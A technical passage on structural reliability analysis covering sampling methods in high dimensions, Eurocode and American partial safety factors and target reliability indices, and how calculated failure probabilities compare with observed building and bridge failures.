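Directional simulation starts every line at the origin. It writes u = ra, where a is a random unit vector and r is the distance from the origin. The direction and the distance are independent, and r² follows a chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom, one for each input. As Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, the engineer draws N directions, finds the radius rᵢ at which failure begins in each, and averages the probabilities of lying farther out:

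p ≈ (1/N) Σ [1 − χ²ₙ(rᵢ²)],

where χ²ₙ is the chi-square distribution function. A direction that never reaches failure contributes zero.

The formula assumes that once a ray enters the failure region, it stays there. If the system becomes safe again farther out, the engineer has to find all the crossings. The search must also be accurate, because a radius that is too small makes the estimated failure probability too high.

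Directional simulation works well when the failure boundary is a sphere around the origin, a shape for which FORM is inaccurate. If a system fails whenever u lies more than 3 from the origin, the radius is the same in every direction, so sampling one direction gives the exact probability for any number of inputs. The method also needs no design point, and it can handle several failure regions as long as the sampled directions cover them.

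A flat boundary is a much harder case. The table gives the number of directions needed for a 10 per cent error when β = 4.

| Number of inputs | Directions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 670 |
| 10 | 42,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| Plain Monte Carlo, any number | 3.2 million points |

*Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) explains that covering a high-dimensional sphere takes many directions, and that a large share of them may point into the safe set. With 1,000 inputs, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to α. A ray reaches the boundary at a radius typical of random samples only if it lies within about 83 degrees of α, and only about one direction in 30,000 does. These directions are as rare as failures in plain Monte Carlo. Directional importance sampling draws them more often and corrects for this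 with weights, but it requires knowing which directions they are.

### Where random samples lie

The squared distance from the origin, ‖U‖², has mean n and variance 2n, so the distance is close to √n, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 for any large n. With 1,000 inputs, 95 per cent of samples lie at a distance between 30.2 and 33.0. Almost no samples fall near the origin, even though the density is highest there, because that region has so little volume.

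A design point with β = 4 is far inside this shell. The probability that a random sample lies within a distance of 4 from the origin is about 10⁻⁶⁸⁶, whereas the failure probability for a flat boundary is 0.0000317.

| Point, with n = 1,000 and β = 4 | Distance from origin | Component along α | Angle to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design point | 4 | 4 | 0° |
| Typical random sample | 31.6 | −2 to 2 | about 90° |
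| Typical failure, flat boundary | 31.9 | 4.2 | 82° |
| Typical sample drawn around the design point | 31.9 | 2 to 6 | 83° |

A typical failure is thus nearly 32 units from the design point, where the density is about 10²¹⁷ times lower than at the design point itself. But it differs from an ordinary sample only in its component along α. Knowing α is enough to calculate the probability, so FORM is still exact and line sampling still needs only one line.

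Importance sampling can also work, for the reason given in the last row. Moving the sampling density to the design point shifts each sample by 4 along α and leaves the other 999 components unchanged, so the samples fall where failures occur. About 450 samples are still enough for a 10 per cent error.

However, the spread of the sampling density must not change. *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2002) found that design-point densities remain applicable if their covariance matrix stays close to the identity matrix. Increasing the standard deviation by 10 per cent in all 999 directions along the boundary moves the samples out to a radius of about 35 and multiplies the second moment of the weights by about four million.

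Au and Beck also found that densities built from random failed samples generally do not work in many dimensions. This is because a failed sample lies about 31.6 units along the boundary from the design point, and misplacing a density's centre by that much multiplies the second moment by about 10⁴³⁴.

Chiron describes another sampler, by Wang and Song, that uses the shell. It fixes the radius at √n and fits a mixture to the distribution of directions only. With 1,000 inputs, each mixture component has 1,001 parameters, compared with about 500,000 for a general normal density. Chiron warns that fixing the radius can be inaccurate for 50 to 200 inputs.

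### The case against the design point

Schuëller and co-authors' *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) concludes that procedures that work well with few inputs may become impractical as the number grows, but that some Monte Carlo methods can handle problems with many inputs. Katafygiotis and Zuev's *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (2008) explains the difficulty geometrically. They called the shell the important ring and, by Chiron's account, pointed out that design points typically lie outside it, so the neighbourhood of a design point contains a negligible share of the probability. Vořechovský cites the same paper as explaining why importance sampling around the design point becomes impractical.

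The observation about the neighbourhood is correct, but it also holds for a flat boundary, where design-point methods work perfectly, so it does not establish the conclusion on its own. The conclusion depends on whether the boundary still resembles its tangent plane about 32 units from the design point.

Even a slight curvature matters at that distance, because its effect accumulates over the directions. If the boundary curves away from the origin with κ = 0.001 in all 999 directions, the failure probability is about one ninth of FORM's estimate. Chiron cites an example of such inaccuracy in many dimensions from a 2010 paper by Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller on the role of the design point.

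The direction of the design point, α, is still useful in this example. The distance b(v) hardly varies from line to line, so a single line parallel to α gives the probability to within about 10 per cent. FORM, which uses the same design point, is wrong by a factor of nine.

A different failure set can make the direction almost useless. Suppose a system fails if u₁ reaches 4, or if the sum of squares of the other 999 inputs reaches 1,150. If those inputs describe a noisy load, the second condition is met when the load's total energy is too high. The design point is at a distance of 4, and the second region begins at 33.9, more than eight times as far away. Yet the second region has a probability of about 0.0006, some 19 times that of the first. A search would correctly find the design point, but nearly all failures would occur in the second region.

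This is consistent with Breitung's asymptotic result, which keeps the number of inputs fixed and lets the boundary recede. If both parts of the boundary move outwards by only 5 per cent, the first region becomes about 1,000 times as probable as the second. But the engineer needs the probability for the actual boundary, and cannot tell from β alone which case applies.

Whether real structures resemble the first example or the second is an empirical question. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* says that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with a large number of inputs, but that it provides no way to tell how accurate its answer is. Chiron likewise says that design-point importance sampling performs well only when the limit state function is roughly linear.

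### Subset simulation and Breitung's counterexamples

The main alternative to the design-point methods is subset simulation, which estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. It moves random samples through nested sets g ≤ c₁, g ≤ c₂ and so on, with falling thresholds, until they reach g ≤ 0. At each stage, the algorithm commonly keeps the tenth of the samples with the lowest g and replaces the rest with new samples generated by random walks from those it kept. A probability of 10⁻⁵ then takes five stages.

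*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) describes subset simulation as an efficient way to solve general reliability problems using only an input–output model of the system.

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, looked for cases where this claim fails. In one of his examples, a system with two inputs fails when u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4. With linear limit state functions, subset simulation gave about the right probability, 0.0000317. Breitung then replaced the second function, 4 + u₂, with a logistic function that has the same sign as 4 + u₂ everywhere. The failure boundary stayed the same, but the samples went to the wrong region and the estimate fell to 0.00000029, more than 100 times too low.

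The Hasofer–Lind index is the same for both forms, but a plain HL-RF search for the design point also fails on the logistic form. The curve is almost flat at the origin, so the first step overshoots to about u₂ = −745, where the gradient vanishes. Gerasimov and Vořechovský note that other methods, not only design-point searches, assume that g falls towards the most central failure point. In practice, the HL-RF search visibly breaks down, while subset simulation returns a plausible number.

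Breitung's paper usually shows individual runs, which cannot establish how often the method fails. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated two of his examples 10,000 times each, changing a constant in one of them. In the first example, g initially falls fastest towards a minor failure region. The true probability is 0.0000319. With 500 samples per stage, the estimates averaged 0.0000323, but most were far too low and a few were far too high, with a typical error of a factor of about 80. The coefficient of variation was 2.9, while plain Monte Carlo with the same 4,500 evaluations would have given 2.6.

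The second example has four equally important failure regions, where g = c − |u₁u₂| is negative. Breitung found all four in only nine of 50 runs and argued that this could cause systematic underestimation. Kanjilal and Bect also missed regions, but their average estimates were 4 to 14 per cent too high. The samples that reach one region replace those that would have reached the others, so missing a region here matters for understanding the failure modes but not for the total probability.

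Kanjilal and Bect's method divides the space into bins of directions and gives each bin its own thresholds. In the first example, a good division reduced the typical error from a factor of 80 to a factor of about 3, while a poor one brought no improvement. Using one bin per combination of signs isn't feasible with many inputs, since 1,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

### What the benchmarks decide

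All of Breitung's 2017 examples have two inputs. They refute the claim that subset simulation works regardless of geometry, because one counterexample is enough, but they don't show how well it performs in many dimensions.

Subset simulation has performed well in published tests with many inputs. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) used a flat boundary with 1,000 inputs and a true failure probability of 0.001. Three stages of 1,000 samples gave an estimate of 0.00106. *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (2022) used a flat boundary with β = 4 and up to 1,000 inputs. Above 100 inputs, subset simulation was more accurate than two sequential forms of importance sampling and needed less computation.

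These results show that a large number of inputs does not by itself make subset simulation fail. They cannot show that it is better than using the design point, because FORM is exact for both problems and line sampling solves them with one line. Comparing the two approaches requires problems with curved boundaries and several failure regions in many dimensions. Pradlwarter, Schuëller, Koutsourelakis and Charmpis tested line sampling on a set of common benchmark problems in 2007. Such a benchmark can measure how much computation a method needs on the chosen problems and can disprove a claim of general success or failure, but it cannot establish how often engineers will meet a problem with a different shape.

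It also cannot settle Breitung's broader claim, in *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, that subset simulation is "a disguised importance sampling method" for finding the neighbourhoods of design points. The description is fair with two inputs, where the final samples gather near a design point. With 1,000 inputs and a flat boundary, the samples are near the design point only in their component along α and are about 32 units away in the other directions. In the energy example, most failures are not near the design point in any sense.

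Breitung concedes in *Is it time to adjust the sails?* that finding design points is not enough in high-dimensional spaces. He proposes first reducing the number of dimensions, then running a new global search for the lowest value of g on each of a series of spheres around the origin. He admits this takes longer than subset simulation.

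## Target reliability and safety factors in design codes

For ordinary buildings, code committees do the reliability calculations in advance and condense the results into safety factors. The designer applies these factors to specified loads and strengths, without searching for a design point or drawing samples.

### From the design point to a safety factor

Suppose a committee wants every beam to have a reliability index of at least βₜ. If g is linear in standard normal space, the committee only needs to check one point, βₜα, which lies at the target distance in the importance direction. The two-variable beam has G(u) = 20(3 − α·u), so at this point G = 20(3 − βₜ), which is negative for any target above 3.

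In the original units, the coordinates of that point are the design values of the inputs:

xᵢ,d = Fᵢ⁻¹(Φ(αᵢβₜ)),

where Fᵢ is the distribution function of input i. For a normal input this is μᵢ + αᵢβₜσᵢ. With βₜ = 3.8, the beam has a design resistance of 132.6 and a design load effect of 148.6. It would meet the target if the first were at least as large as the second, but it falls short by 16.

This check still requires α, which differs from structure to structure. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, therefore allow fixed values of 0.8 for resistance and −0.7 for load. The signs are the reverse of those in the importance direction, because the Eurocode convention points from failure towards safety. The design values become

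R_d = 160 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 12 = 123.5 and

S_d = 100 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 16 = 142.6.

The beam fails this check too. The resistance falls below its design value with probability Φ(−3.04) = 0.0012, and the load effect exceeds its design value with probability Φ(−2.66) = 0.0039. The same probabilities define the design values of non-normal inputs. If the load followed a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, its design value would be 162.

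The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1, so the fixed values are usually slightly conservative. For two independent normal variables, a design that only just passes has

β/βₜ = (0.8σ_R + 0.7σ_S)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²).

This ratio is 1.04 for the beam and never exceeds 1.06. It falls below 1 when one standard deviation is much larger than the other. EN 1990, which sets the basis of design for the other Eurocodes, permits the fixed values when σ_S/σ_R lies between 0.16 and 7.6. At the upper limit the ratio is 0.80, so a design that passes the check for a target β of 3.8 may have a β of only 3.03.

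Designers usually start from characteristic values, which are specified fractiles of the strengths and loads, rather than working with design values directly. For a strength, this is typically the value that 5 per cent of specimens fall below, here 160 − 1.645 × 12 = 140.3. For wind or snow, it is the value with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. If the beam's load effect S is the maximum over 50 years and the yearly maxima are independent, S stays below that value with probability 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, so the characteristic load effect is 94.4.

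The partial safety factors link the two kinds of value:

γ_M = R_k/R_d = 140.3/123.5 = 1.14 and γ_F = S_d/S_k = 142.6/94.4 = 1.51.

The designer divides the characteristic strength by γ_M, multiplies the characteristic load by γ_F, and checks that the resulting strength is at least as large as the resulting load. The Eurocodes set γ_F to 1.50 for variable loads and 1.35 for permanent ones. American codes use the same scheme, called load and resistance factor design, but multiply the nominal strength by a resistance factor φ below 1.

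### The targets and their reference periods

A target index applies to a specific reference period and usually to a consequence class, which describes how much harm a failure would do. The table compares targets from the 2002 edition of EN 1990, NIST's 1980 report and *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code published by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS).

| Code and case | β for one year | β for 50 years |
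|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, low consequences | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| EN 1990, medium consequences | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| EN 1990, high consequences | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| JCSS, minor consequences | 3.7 | – |
| JCSS, moderate consequences | 4.2 | – |
| JCSS, large consequences | 4.4 | – |
| NIST, dead load with live load or snow | – | 3.0 |
| NIST, with wind | – | 2.5 |
| NIST, with earthquake | – | 1.75 |

The JCSS values are for structures where extra safety has a normal cost. For failures with moderate consequences, the target index falls to 3.3 if extra safety is expensive and rises to 4.4 if it is cheap. ISO 2394:2015, the international standard on structural reliability, gives the same targets and adds minimum values to protect life.

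With β = 3, the beam exactly meets the American target for dead and live load but misses the European one. Small differences in β correspond to large differences in failure probability. *Load and resistance factor design* equates one unit of β very roughly with a factor of ten, but under the normal distribution the factor is 17 between β = 2 and 3, 43 between 3 and 4, and 110 between 4 and 5. The European target for 50 years nominally allows about one nineteenth of the failure probability that the American one does. However, the two committees calculated their indices with different models of loads and strengths, so European buildings are not necessarily nineteen times as safe.

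The second generation of EN 1990 lets national authorities choose the target reliability. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 Eurocode*, calls 3.8 the "central" reference value. The new edition adds a lowest and a highest consequence class, CC0 and CC4, and gives the authorities more guidance on choosing a target. It explicitly makes no allowance for gross human errors. BSI's *Eurocode*, the British edition, includes an amendment of March 2026, but the first generation remains the applicable standard in the United Kingdom until its withdrawal on 30 March 2028.

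### One year and 50 years

If failures in different years are independent, a structure survives 50 years with the probability of surviving one year raised to the power of 50:

Φ(β₅₀) = Φ(β₁)⁵⁰.

A one-year reliability index of β = 4.7 means a failure probability of 0.0000013. Over 50 years this becomes 0.000065, which corresponds to β = 3.83, close to the 3.8 in EN 1990. The match is less close for the other two classes, where the same calculation gives 3.2 and 4.4 and EN 1990 lists 3.3 and 4.3.

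In practice, failures in different years are dependent, for example because repeated loads act on the same uncertain resistance. If every uncertain quantity stayed constant from year to year, β₅₀ would equal β₁. In an intermediate case, constant quantities contribute 90 per cent of the variance of a linear g, and the yearly load maxima contribute the rest. With β₁ = 4.7, the failure probability for 50 years is 13 times that for one year, compared with about 50 times if the years were independent, and β₅₀ is about 4.15.

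A structure can therefore meet one target and miss the other. If its uncertainty did not change over time and it just met the 50-year target of 3.8, all the risk would fall in the first year. Its index for that year would also be 3.8, and its failure probability would be about 56 times the one-year limit. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, calculated the reliability of many structural elements for both periods and recommend that EN 1990 switch to a one-year period.

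### Calibration to accepted designs

The choice of a target such as 3.0 or 3.8 needs a separate justification. Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell set targets for American buildings by calibration in NIST's 1980 report. They took members that satisfied the codes of the time, calculated each member's β from the best available statistics on loads and strengths, and chose targets representative of those values.

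| Loads | β of existing steel and concrete beams | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and live | 2.5 (steel), 2.8 (concrete) | 3.0 |
| Dead and snow | 2.9 (steel), 3.1 (concrete) | 3.0 |
| Dead, live and wind | approaches 2 where wind dominates | 2.5 |
| Dead, live and earthquake | 1.5 to 2.1 | 1.75 |

These typical values come from a wide range. Concrete beams with minimum shear reinforcement had a β of 2.0 in shear, while some brick walls built under inspection had a β of 7.4. Taken literally, a β of 7.4 means that about one such wall in 15 trillion fails, a rate too low to confirm from records of real walls.

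The next step was to find factors that bring new designs close to the targets. For each design situation i, the team calculated the nominal resistance Rᵢ* that would meet the target exactly and the resistance Rᵢ that a proposed set of factors would require. They then looked for the factors that minimise

Σ pᵢ(Rᵢ* − Rᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the weight of situation i. The weights were best estimates without extensive data behind them, but the results depended more on the range of load ratios than on the weights within it.

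The published factors are a compromise between this optimum and what engineers would accept. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team doubted that the profession would accept such a low value and fixed it at 1.2. The best live load factor was then 2.10 for steel beams and 1.83 for beams with the common grade of reinforcement. The team chose 1.6 for all materials, and for snow as well, so that designers could combine steel, concrete and timber in one building without changing the loads. Lower resistance factors can make up the difference. The optimum for steel beams under dead and live load, for example, drops from 0.96 to 0.78. The resulting rule is

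φRₙ ≥ 1.2Dₙ + 1.6Lₙ,

where Rₙ, Dₙ and Lₙ are the nominal resistance, dead load and live load. In representative examples with φ = 0.85, the index of steel beams now ranged from 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules.

Members that resist wind and earthquakes had lower reliability indices than members that carry only gravity loads, and nobody could fully explain why. The report suggests that the difference may be only apparent, because cladding and neighbouring members share wind loads in ways that the calculation ignores. But buildings could also have been too weak against wind or needlessly strong against gravity. The team kept the lower values in the calibration and left the question to the profession.

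A calibrated index therefore shows that new designs are consistent with accepted ones, but not how often either kind fails. Suppose that engineers have long been satisfied with beams like the two-variable example. With a standard deviation of 16 for the load effect, calibration gives a target index of 3.0 and a failure probability of 0.00135. Had the committee assumed a standard deviation of 24, the same beam would have had an index of 2.24 and a failure probability of 0.013. Using 2.24 as the target with the larger standard deviation would again require a mean resistance of 160. The design rule is the same in both cases, although the calculated probabilities differ by a factor of nine.

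This makes calibrated rules robust against errors in the statistics, provided that new structures resemble the old ones. The errors no longer cancel when the mix of loads is different. If the standard deviation of the load effect were halved, so that the committee assumed 8 in the first version and 12 in the second, the first would require a mean resistance of 143 and the second 138. Calibration is also harder for materials with a short record. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, pays special attention to three such materials covered by the second generation of Eurocodes: structural glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membranes.

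### How closely the Eurocodes meet their target

According to the same background report, as quoted by Formichi, designs with the factors 1.35 and 1.50 meet the 50-year target index of 3.8 on average "with sufficient accuracy". Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested this on 810 design situations covering nine combinations of material and failure mode, weighting each situation by how common it is. The average index was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three rules for combining loads a country chooses.

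Under the rule with the highest average index, individual indices ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from 0.008 to 0.0000034. Much of this spread comes from the Eurocodes' use of the same factor of 1.50 for all variable loads, although snow is harder to predict than the load on an office floor. Köhler and colleagues calculated separate factors that minimise the squared deviations from the target.

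| Load | Present factor | Optimised factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Imposed (people and furniture) | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |

The optimised factors reduced the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24. The background report still advises caution about such a large change, because the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Köhler and colleagues know of no reports that any of the three rules has led to more failures in roughly twenty years of use. This is weak evidence about which rule is best, because all three imply failure rates so low that differences between them would not show up easily. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of targets and load factors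 as ongoing.

National choices add to the spread. In a comparison by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the reliability index at a typical load ratio ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom. The JRC considers the general level of reliability good and notes that a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members. This holds for structures that can redistribute load, but not for the 13-bar truss, which fails when any bar yields.

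The partial factors alone do not show how safe a code is. For a steel beam with a nominal permanent load effect of 40 and a variable one of 60, the European rule gives 1.35 × 40 + 1.50 × 60 = 144, and the American rule gives 1.2 × 40 + 1.6 × 60 = 144. The American code then divides by a resistance factor of 0.85, which raises the required nominal strength to 169. The European factor for steel is 1.0, so the required strength stays at 144. Yet the European beam is stronger on average. Its mean strength is 1.39 times the characteristic value in Köhler and colleagues' model, or about 200, while the American beam's is 1.07 times the nominal value in the 1980 report, or about 181. A large part of the European safety margin therefore comes from the definition of characteristic strength and a cautious strength formula.

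### Targets from costs and the value of saving a life

Code writers can choose a target reliability by asking how much safety is worth paying for, instead of copying accepted practice. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) cites the ISO 2394 requirement that structures be suited to their use "in an economic way". A stronger structure costs more to build but has lower expected losses from failure, so some level of strength minimizes the total cost.

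Suppose that raising the one-year index by one unit adds 0.35 per cent to the cost of a building, and that a failure costs three times as much as the building. With future losses discounted at 5 per cent a year, the present value of a constant yearly loss is 20 times that loss. In units of the building's cost, the part of the total that depends on β is

0.0035β + 3 × 20 × Φ(−β).

Setting the derivative to zero gives φ(β) = 0.0035/60, where φ is the standard normal density, so the optimal index is 4.2. Making safety ten times as expensive would lower the optimum to 3.6, and making failure ten times as expensive would raise it to 4.7. The optimum is therefore not very sensitive to the cost estimates, which helps when the costs are not known accurately.

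JCSS derived its targets from cost-benefit analyses of simple representative structures. It classifies consequences by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost. When this ratio exceeds about 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, it recommends a full analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built. The targets are lower for existing structures, because strengthening them is expensive, and for very uncertain loads such as earthquakes, because high reliability against them costs too much. This expense is an economic reason for the low American index for earthquakes, although the 1980 team obtained the index by calibration.

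Cost optimisation becomes controversial when people may die, because it then requires a price for a human life. JCSS describes how to avoid setting that price by calculating the cost per life saved and comparing it with the cost in similar systems. Suppose the building in the example costs €20 million and its collapse would kill ten people. Raising the one-year index from 4.2 to 4.7 costs €35,000 and prevents an average of 0.006 deaths over 50 years, so each life saved costs about €5.8 million.

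ISO 2394:2015 sets a minimum requirement based on this comparison. It uses the life quality index, which combines income and life expectancy, to estimate how much a society should be willing to spend on reducing the risk of death. The minimum one-year reliability index is 3.1 where saving lives is expensive, 3.7 where the cost is medium and 4.2 where it is cheap. An owner may choose a higher reliability index for economic reasons, but not a lower one.

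Unlike calibrated targets, economic targets give a reason for the chosen level of safety, but they depend more heavily on the calculated probabilities. In calibration, an error common to old and new designs largely cancels. In cost optimisation, the committee multiplies the failure probability by a sum of money or a number of deaths, so any error in the probability changes the expected loss in proportion. If the true failure probability in the example were ten times the calculated one, strengthening the building might save ten times as many lives for the same €35,000. JCSS says that its targets are compatible with calibration studies and statistical observations. However, the targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error or ignorance.

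## Calculated probabilities compared with observed structural failures

The European target index of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.00007 in 50 years, or about one member in 14,000. The two-variable beam would meet this target if its mean resistance were 176 instead of 160, but that does not establish that about one in 14,000 such beams would actually fail. Proske and Schmid (2022) note in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* that other disciplines commonly compare calculated with observed failure rates, but the construction industry often rejects the comparison.

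### What the failure records count

The best-known survey of structural failures, published in 1976 by Matousek and Schneider of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, covers about 800 cases supplied by insurance companies. An online summary, *Human Error Causes Most Engineering Disasters*, reports 504 deaths and 592 injuries. Later writers usually cite the survey for attributing about three quarters of the cases to human error. It omits failures that never reached an insurer. It also does not give the number of sound structures or how many of them contain similar errors, so one cannot use it to calculate a failure rate or how much an error raises the probability of failure.

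*Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers just over 500 failures between 1989 and 2000, in which 76 people died, according to Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail*. The failures ranged from collapse to damage so serious that the bridge had to close, according to KPBS's *Study answers question of why bridges collapse* (2007). Floods and scour, the removal of riverbed from around the foundations by flowing water, caused almost 53 per cent of the failures. Overload and collisions caused another 20 per cent. The bridges were 52.5 years old on average, so many of them were built before there were any reliability targets.

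The United States has about 600,000 highway bridges, so 503 failures in 12 years is a rate of roughly 0.00007 per bridge per year. By coincidence, the European target allows the same probability over 50 years. In a 2014 thesis on American bridge failures, Cook estimated a rate three times as high, about one bridge in 4,700 a year, despite counting only partial and total collapses.

Under-reporting probably explains much of the difference. In *United States Bridge Failures, 1951–1988*, Harik and colleagues (1990) collected 114 failures from engineering magazines, a national newspaper and a Kentucky newspaper. They left out failures during construction and bridges closed as a precaution. Only one of the 35 failures reported in the Kentucky newspaper appeared in the national sources. Collisions were the main cause in this collection, whereas floods were the main cause in Wardhana and Hadipriono's,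 which includes the major flood of 1993. The ranking of causes depends on the period and on which failures newspapers choose to report.

A single average rate also hides changes over time. In *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*, Proske (2019) combined many earlier studies and found that collapse frequencies have now fallen to their lowest level.

For buildings, Proske and Schmid give a worldwide collapse frequency of 0.0000033 a year, excluding earthquakes and floods. Over 50 years this is 0.00017, a little over twice the European target probability. They usually take collapse to mean a sequence of member failures that destroys the building beyond repair, but mention a wider definition that includes partial collapse. They divide by the estimated stock of buildings, about 1.3 billion in their earthquake calculation. Many collapses in countries without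 good records probably go uncounted.

They compared this frequency with 21 published reliability analyses, whose results ranged from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year. Without accidental loads such as earthquakes, the calculated median was 0.0000106, or 3.2 times the observed frequency. Including these loads raised the calculated median to 0.0006. They estimated that it also raised the observed frequency by a factor of 3 to 20. The paper gives the upper end of this observed range as 0.0007, but 20 times 0.0000033 is 0.00007. With this correction, the calculated median is about 9 to 60 times the observed frequency, rather than the paper's "just below 1 to well over 20" times.

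Proske and Schmid conclude that the calculations are conservative on average. This is weak evidence about any particular calculation, because the 21 analyses are not a representative sample of the world's buildings. Calculated and observed failures are also different events. A calculated failure usually means that one member exceeds one limit state at one place, which may not bring down the building.

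### Why the numbers differ

Some causes of failure are missing from the calculation. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues point out that structures fail more often from gross errors and abnormal loads than from a peak in an ordinary load coinciding with low strength. They model these errors and loads as hazards that occur at a given annual rate. A hazard that destroys one structure in a million each year adds 0.00005 to the probability of failure over 50 years, which is most of the 0.00007 that the target allows. Strengthening a bridge's girders does not stop a flood from washing away the ground under its piers. Proske argues that engineers can control such loads if they consider them in the correct order of magnitude, and that adding further factors to the calculation would bring its results closer to the observed frequencies.

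Other omissions make the calculated probability too high. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) examines both "hidden safeties", reserves of strength that ordinary code calculations leave out, and a structure's ability to carry loads after one member has reached its limit. Conservative strength formulas also raise the calculated probability. But a model can err in either direction. JCSS's *Model Uncertainties* states that a model is usually incomplete and inexact, so its prediction contains an error even if every input is known.

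A calculated failure probability can match the observed failure rate because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that a calculation leaves out gross errors, which cause nine out of ten real failures, and that ignoring load sharing makes its result ten times too high for the remaining failures. The calculated and observed rates would then agree.

### Putting human error into the calculation

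One proposal treats errors as another random input. *Checking Models in Structural Design* cites early models by Kupfer and Rackwitz (1980) and Lind (1983). In a simple version, one beam in 100 contains an undetected error that lowers its mean resistance by 40. The overall failure probability is a weighted average of the probabilities for sound and defective beams.

| Mean resistance | Without errors | One beam in 100 defective |
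|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.00135 | 0.0029 |
| 176 | 0.00007 | 0.00043 |

Strengthening the beam reduces the failure probability by a factor of 19 without human errors, but only by a factor of 7 with them. Leaving errors out therefore exaggerates the benefit of extra strength. Including them also lets an engineer compare strengthening a beam with improving inspection. For example, catching half the errors would lower the second beam's failure probability from 0.00043 to 0.00025.

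One objection to modelling such errors is that nobody knows how often they occur or how much strength they remove. The three studies of human failure in Proske and Schmid's collection give results from 0.0000064 to 0.086 a year, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A model also covers only the kinds of error that someone has thought of. Ditlevsen's *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983) therefore recommends keeping two separate numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone a project is to gross errors.

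*Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures* tries to include human error without assigning it an ordinary probability. It rates 23 major accidents against a list of statements about possible causes and combines the ratings using fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. Human error was the dominant cause. But every structure in the sample had failed, so the ratings cannot show how well the method would distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones.

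A literature review by van Gelder and co-authors reports that research continues on both how to model errors and how to find their causes. Vrouwenvelder accepts that reliability analysis could in principle cover every uncertainty, but notes that present practice also relies on quality assurance and on robust design, which limits the damage when something unforeseen happens. Ditlevsen's two numbers represent what the data support more accurately than a single total would. Still, anyone dividing a fixed budget between steel and inspection needs at least a rough estimate of the effect of errors.

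### Sensitivity to the tails

Even if nobody made mistakes and the model included every hazard, the calculated probability would still depend on distributions that data barely determine. The table shows the effect of changing one distribution at a time for the beam with a mean resistance of 176, with all means and standard deviations kept the same.

| Resistance | Load | Failure probability | Equivalent β |
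|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.00007 | 3.80 |
| Lognormal | Normal | 0.00005 | 3.89 |
| Normal | Lognormal | 0.00048 | 3.30 |
| Normal | Gumbel | 0.0020 | 2.88 |

The highest probability is 40 times the lowest. A lognormal resistance makes the beam slightly safer because very low strengths become rarer, while the other two changes make very high loads more common. The Gumbel load multiplies this beam's failure probability by 28, compared with five for the original beam. The probability of a rarer failure depends more on values that nobody has observed.

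JCSS's *Annex D* says that reducing uncertainty about the type of distribution takes an unrealistic amount of data. It therefore recommends standardising this choice. (Tests of automated vehicles depend in a similar way on the assumed distribution of traffic scenarios.)

Engineers call uncertainty about the right distribution epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge, whereas aleatory uncertainty comes from natural variation. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two often occur together. For instance, wind varies naturally, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so Li and colleagues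 regard the model of this variation as epistemic.

A failure probability averaged over uncertain load models may not match the observed failure rate. If an engineer considers the normal and Gumbel load models equally likely, the overall failure probability is the average of 0.00007 and 0.0020, or about 0.001. This corresponds to about 100 failures in 100,000 beams. But if all the beams have the same kind of load, either about 7 or about 200 will fail, depending on which model is correct, and building more beams would not bring the observed rate closer to the average.

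*Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), which reviews a method for assessing earthquake hazards, questions whether analysts need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### What the number means

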